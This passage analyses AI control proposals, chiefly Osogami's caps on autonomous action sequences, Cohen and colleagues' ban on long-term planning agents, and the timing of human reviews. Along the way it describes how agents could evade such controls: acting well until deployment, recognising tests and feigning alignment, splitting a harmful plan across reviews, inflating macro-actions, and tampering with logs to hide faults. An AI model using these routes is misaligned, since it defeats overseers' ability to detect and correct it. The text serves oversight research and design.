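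### The horizon that has to be short

The argument that a myopic agent won't seek power holds only if its objective horizon ends before the resources it acquires can make up for the score it gave up to get them. Designers have to measure the horizon and that time in the same units, and use the acquisition time of the fastest agent they expect to run. BoMAI's sealed room makes this calculation unnecessary for resources outside the room, because nothing the agent gains outside can count towards its current score.

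The argument against deception also needs a short objective horizon, one that ends before the agent is free from further correction. Suppose training ends in 90 days and an agent always cares about the next seven. It has no reason to deceive anyone today. On day 84, however, deployment comes within its horizon, and the agent could start to behave well in order to be deployed, even though its goal hasn't changed. An agent that cares only about what happens before the end of a one-hour episode doesn't have this problem, as long as deployment isn't part of the episode and the agent can tell which episode it is in.

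Both arguments require the trained agent's own goals, not only its training, to have a short horizon. A limit on the number of decisions matters only if it also shortens the period over which the agent cares about outcomes.

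## Caps on autonomous action

The arguments about power-seeking and deception depend on what a trained agent cares about, and nobody can yet check that reliably. Another approach is to limit what the agent does, whatever it wants. For example, its operators could make it stop after 100 actions and wait for a person to review its work.

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposes that regulators impose such limits. He is concerned with existential risk, here meaning human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe. People usually design an agent's *action space*, the set of actions it can take, and can therefore leave out any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action should be harmless on its own in normal circumstances. A few such actions in a row aren't much different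 from one, but nobody can be certain that thousands or millions of them, chosen to work together, are still safe.

Osogami therefore wants to extend the permitted length of action sequences gradually. He calls a sequence *acceptable* if its existential risk is low and *strongly acceptable* if the risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, agents may take T actions in a row on their own. An agent that hasn't finished after T actions can consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Osogami offers this as a baseline for further research and doesn't claim it solves the problem.

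### Why count actions

Existing rules often measure computation instead. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami thinks this is a poor guide to agents that do much of their reasoning after training. The computation they use while reasoning is also hard to regulate. Agents can store results and reuse them later, for instance, so it isn't clear where one run ends and another begins.

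Much safety research, including work on impact measures, judges an action by the state of the world before or after it. Osogami objects that nobody can observe the full state of an open-ended environment, and nobody knows which parts of it would warn of an unprecedented catastrophe. An agent's actions are much easier to record.

A permitted sequence then has to be safe from any starting state that would normally occur without the agent. Osogami accepts that this requirement may look too strict, but suggests that the starting state may not matter much in practice. His example is an *ergodic* process, which settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. He concedes that real environments are rarely ergodic. An environment where extinction is possible is not ergodic, because an ergodic process can always return to a state it has left.

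The starting state can matter in ordinary cases too. Deleting an old backup is harmless while the original files are intact but disastrous if the disk holding them has failed. Disks fail in normal use, so a regulator would have to either forbid the deletion or require the agent to check the disk first, which means observing part of the state.

Osogami leaves open which actions count toward the limit. He suggests counting those with tangible effects, such as requests to other software (API calls) and interactions with people or physical systems. Writing a single token or updating an internal state may be too minor to count. If so, an agent could think for an hour between two counted actions. He claims that the number of possible dangerous sequences grows with the length of the sequence, not that every longer sequence is more dangerous.

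### From T − 1 to T

Osogami's appendix gives a mathematical reason for allowing one more action. Suppose an unknown function g measures how dangerous a sequence z is, and z is acceptable if g(z) is at most 0. Suppose also that the danger of two sequences never differs by more than the distance d between them. If a known sequence z₀ has a safety margin of ε, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε, and z is within a distance ε of it, then

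g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

and z is acceptable. In one of his examples, d is the difference in length, ε is 1, and the known set contains all sequences of up to 1,000 actions. It follows that sequences of 1,001 actions are acceptable.

If distance depends only on length, any two sequences of 100 actions are at distance zero, so they would have to be equally dangerous, even if one sends 100 birthday greetings and the other 100 threats. The rule can rest on the weaker assumption that one more action raises the danger of the *worst* sequence by no more than a fixed amount.

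Even then, the argument allows only one extra action at a time. It shows that 1,001 actions are acceptable but not that they are strongly acceptable, so it doesn't permit 1,002. Osogami suggests using a newly permitted sequence for a certain period and adding it to the strongly acceptable set if all goes well. If each extra action took a month of trial use, raising a cap from 100 to 1,000 would take 75 years. Regulators could raise the cap in larger steps, but they would then have to assume more about what the extra actions can do. Osogami says he intends his approach to slow the growth of autonomy, though he doesn't set a pace.

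Testers also cannot try every sequence of a given length. With only ten possible actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 actions. They could run a sample, but 10,000 independent runs without a disaster would still be consistent with a disaster rate as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence), which is far too high if the disaster is human extinction. Osogami similarly suggests that comparing agents by their average behaviour may be unsuitable for risks with very low probability and very high impact.

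The most worrying case is a harmful plan that needs many actions, none of them harmful alone. Suppose such a plan takes 500 actions and the cap is 499. Every test ends without harm, so the evidence seems to support raising the cap to 500. Osogami's rule doesn't strictly fail here, because it also requires a strongly acceptable sequence to lead to a safe state, and a state one action away from disaster isn't safe. But regulators can see only that nothing has gone wrong. An agent that understood the rule could also behave well until its cap was high enough to carry out a harmful plan. Osogami warns that agents may recognise tests, or act harmlessly until a date after they have been deployed.

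Reviews have the same problem. If the count restarts after each review, an agent could carry out the 500-action plan in five batches of 100. To restart the count safely, the reviewer would have to know that the world is as safe as it was at the beginning. But Osogami chose to count actions because people can't observe the state of the world well enough to know this.

### Programs, delegation and learning

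The rule also needs a limit on how much one more action can add, and macro-actions remove that limit. If an agent can run any program it writes, one action can do as much as a thousand separate actions. Counting API calls instead of programs partly fixes this, because a program that makes 1,000 calls then uses 1,000 actions. But a single call can still email 100,000 customers or install a scheduled job.

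Delegation is easier to deal with. For several agents, Osogami replaces the sequence with an *action graph*, which contains every agent's actions and shows how they depend on each other. Agents may produce a graph of size N once all graphs of size N − 1 are strongly acceptable. A main agent and its sub-agents would therefore share a single allowance. A central controller can keep count. Without one, the agents have to report their actions to each other.

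Osogami has no solution for agents that work together by chance. Suppose 1,000 shops each use an agent to set prices, and each agent stays within its own cap. The agents' reactions to each other could still raise prices everywhere. Nobody would keep a graph of all their actions, and the shops might not know which of their competitors use agents.

Learning can also change what an action contains. Osogami describes an agent that searches for a good sequence of reasoning steps and then retrains its language model to perform the whole sequence in a single step. He uses this to argue against limits on computation, but it also affects his own rule. If the steps are only thoughts, the number of counted actions stays the same, although the agent may choose them better than it did when testers collected their evidence. If the steps are actions and the designers turn the learned sequence into one tool,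 a plan of 20 actions can become a single action.

### What the regulator would check

Osogami's safeguards answer some of these objections. Developers or deployers would have to tell a regulator which actions the agent may take on its own, how many it may take before a person intervenes, and how they count those actions. They would also submit evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator could then set different limits for different types of agent, so an agent that controls machinery wouldn't get the same limit as one that makes pictures.

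The declared action space matters most for macro-actions. Osogami says an agent isn't fit for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can ensure the safety of each action. An agent that can run any program would fail this test. His proposal therefore addresses macro-actions, but it would exclude many general-purpose coding agents unless their developers restricted what the programs can do.

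Under the safeguards, developers choose what counts as one action. Osogami expects them to define actions so that their agents can do useful work, but that goal also gives them a reason to make each action large. If one company counts every change to a database as an action and another counts a batch of 1,000 changes as one, the same cap allows the second company's agent 1,000 times as many changes. The regulator would have to judge the largest effect each action could have as well as the number of actions.

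It is also unclear how to make an agent stop. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, possibly because its objective includes the limit. But an agent rewarded for finishing within 100 actions has a reason to do more with each one. When Harb and colleagues penalised Atari-playing agents for switching options, the agents similarly learned to make each option last longer. An agent with other aims might not stop at all, and Osogami lists reliable halting among the open questions. Operators could avoid relying on the agent's cooperation by putting the counter in separate software that it can't change.

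Osogami would also hold developers and deployers legally responsible for breaking the rules. That may require changes to the law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that current regulatory approaches assume that humans control the regulated activity. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), liability in the UK often depends on what someone expected, knew or intended. A company could have approved every action on an agent's list without expecting the combined effect of 100 of those actions.

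### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* a year before Osogami's paper, proposed a restriction based on what an agent is for. The proposal would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and would strictly control the resources needed to build them. Michael Cohen, who also worked on the sealed-room design BoMAI, discussed it on the Center for AI Policy podcast. The interviewer read out the definition of a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

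This definition uses the objective horizon. An agent that makes a single decision, but chooses it for its effect on a company's profits in ten years, is a long-term planning agent. The definition sets no threshold for "long", but unless an afternoon counts, it excludes an agent that takes a million actions to win a video game this afternoon. Osogami's cap, by contrast, stops the game player early and lets the ten-year planner act.

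Cohen, Kolt and colleagues prefer a ban because they think tests are unlikely to reveal whether a sufficiently capable agent would escape human control. In the podcast, Cohen considers tricking an agent into believing that a simulated escape is real. In his view, researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that this works on agents that don't see through the trick, but the results would be irrelevant to an agent that recognised the test and pretended to be aligned. If he is right, Osogami's evidence from shorter sequences has the same weakness.

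But a ban needs a criterion for which agents it covers. Cohen suggests listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the resources and training that would produce them. The criterion might include a threshold for training computation, though he calls such a threshold rough and crude. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and he accepts that a ban would also stop some harmless agents. Osogami objects that the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues suggest is training computation, which misses abilities an agent gains by reasoning after training.

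The word "designed" in the definition leaves another gap. An agent can learn a long-term goal from short episodes, as in Carlsmith's coin example. The developers of such an agent didn't design it to plan for the long term, so a regulator who reads only the specification would let it through. A cap on actions would still apply to it.

### Work that people can judge on delivery

In their 2022 post *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term from long-term goals by how people can evaluate an AI's work. They say that software developers, engineers and artists have short-term goals because people can judge what they produce on its own merits. Leaders of companies and countries have long-term goals because nobody can assess their strategies with confidence until someone has carried them out. Choosing stocks today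 to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal in this sense, while maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one.

Under this distinction, short-term work can have long-lasting results. In a footnote, Barak and Edelman count designing a bridge as short-term work because engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it, even though its success depends on staying up for many years. The objective horizon can end when the tests do, even if the bridge stands for a century. As with approval in MONA, the quality of the design then depends on how well the tests predict the future. If the tests leave out slow corrosion, a design that rusts through in 30 years can get full marks. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that an AI may exploit weaknesses in the tests, though they think developers can probably deal with this.

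They recommend that AI systems do short-term work and that people, with help from these systems, keep control of strategy. They believe this would sacrifice little, because the further ahead anyone plans, the more the outcome depends on things nobody can predict. In weather forecasting, for example, complex models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days but lose their advantage over longer periods.

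Recent simulations are weak evidence for this view, though they seem to fit it. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight language-model agents ran competing companies for 500 simulated days, and most had negative average returns. *CEO-Bench* (2026) also has models run a simulated company for 500 days. In a 50-day version, none of the models tested finished with more cash than it started with. Since the models also did badly over the shorter period, their failures over 500 days may have little to do with the length of the plan. Losses by the models of mid-2026 also don't show that later ones won't be good at strategy.

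A commenter on Barak and Edelman's post explained how training on short-term work could produce an AI with long-term goals. Suppose a company trains a coding AI on how its software performs in the first hour after release. This rewards good software, but also software that hides its faults by tampering with logs or user reports. Months later the company discovers some of the tampering and trains the AI not to do it. The AI might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only tampering that people would eventually discover. The second lesson would give it a reason to care about what happens long after the first hour. The commenter guessed that there was a 40% chance of significant trouble from such tampering if developers kept using roughly the same methods. Someone replied that companies would have a strong reason to take tampering seriously because it would hurt their profits.

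### One hundred actions between reviews

A cap on actions is meant to give people a chance to intervene, so its usefulness depends on how fast the agent acts. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) measures the length of an agent's work in actions, tokens or clock time, and compares it with the interval at which the person in charge pays attention. If that interval is 100 actions and the cap is set to match, an agent that takes one action a second reaches the cap after 100 seconds, while one that takes an action every ten minutes reaches it after almost 17 hours.

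These two agents cause different problems for a reviewer. Suppose each review takes five minutes and the agent waits for it to finish. In an eight-hour shift, the fast agent's reviewer spends six hours reviewing, and the agent works for only two. The company will be tempted to rush the reviews or raise the cap. The slow agent needs far less attention, but a mistake in its first action might go unnoticed until the next day.

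A time limit alone doesn't solve this either, because the fast agent can take 3,600 actions between hourly reviews. An operator could require a review after 100 actions or one hour, whichever comes first. The fast agent would then stop after 100 seconds, and the slow one would stop after an hour, having taken six actions.

Stopping an agent doesn't stop what it has already set in motion. If the first action after a review does harm, people have to notice and repair it before the damage becomes permanent:

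time until the next review + time to review + time to repair < time during which people can still undo the harm

Suppose a review and a repair take five minutes each. If the only cap is 100 actions, the left-hand side is 11 minutes and 40 seconds for the fast agent and 16 hours and 50 minutes for the slow one.

| Harmful action | People can undo it for | One action a second | One action every ten minutes |
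|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file that has a backup for 24 hours | 24 hours | In time | In time |
| Ordering a payment that leaves the bank after 2 hours | 2 hours | In time | Too late |
| Sending a confidential file to a customer | No time | Too late | Too late |

The figures hold only if a reviewer is always available. If the slow agent reaches its cap at 5 p.m. and nobody reviews it until 9 the next morning, the total rises to almost 33 hours and the backup is gone too.

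Operators can sometimes create more time. If they hold the agent's outgoing messages for two hours and add the hourly review, the slow agent's total falls to 70 minutes, so people can stop both the payment and the confidential file. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) mentions *checkpointing*, which usually means saving a system's state so that people can restore it, but warns that such measures add monitoring work and may slow the agent down. A checkpoint also can't recall a message that has left the company. If nobody can delay or undo an action, a person has to decide on it beforehand. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that governments may want to require explicit human approval for certain types of action.

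People also have to recognise the harm while they can still undo it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* notes that an agent's early errors can cause damage that appears late and is hard to trace. A scheduled job that will fill a disk in its seventh week is easy to remove before then, but a reviewer who looks at it after 70 minutes will see a job that works, and may approve it.
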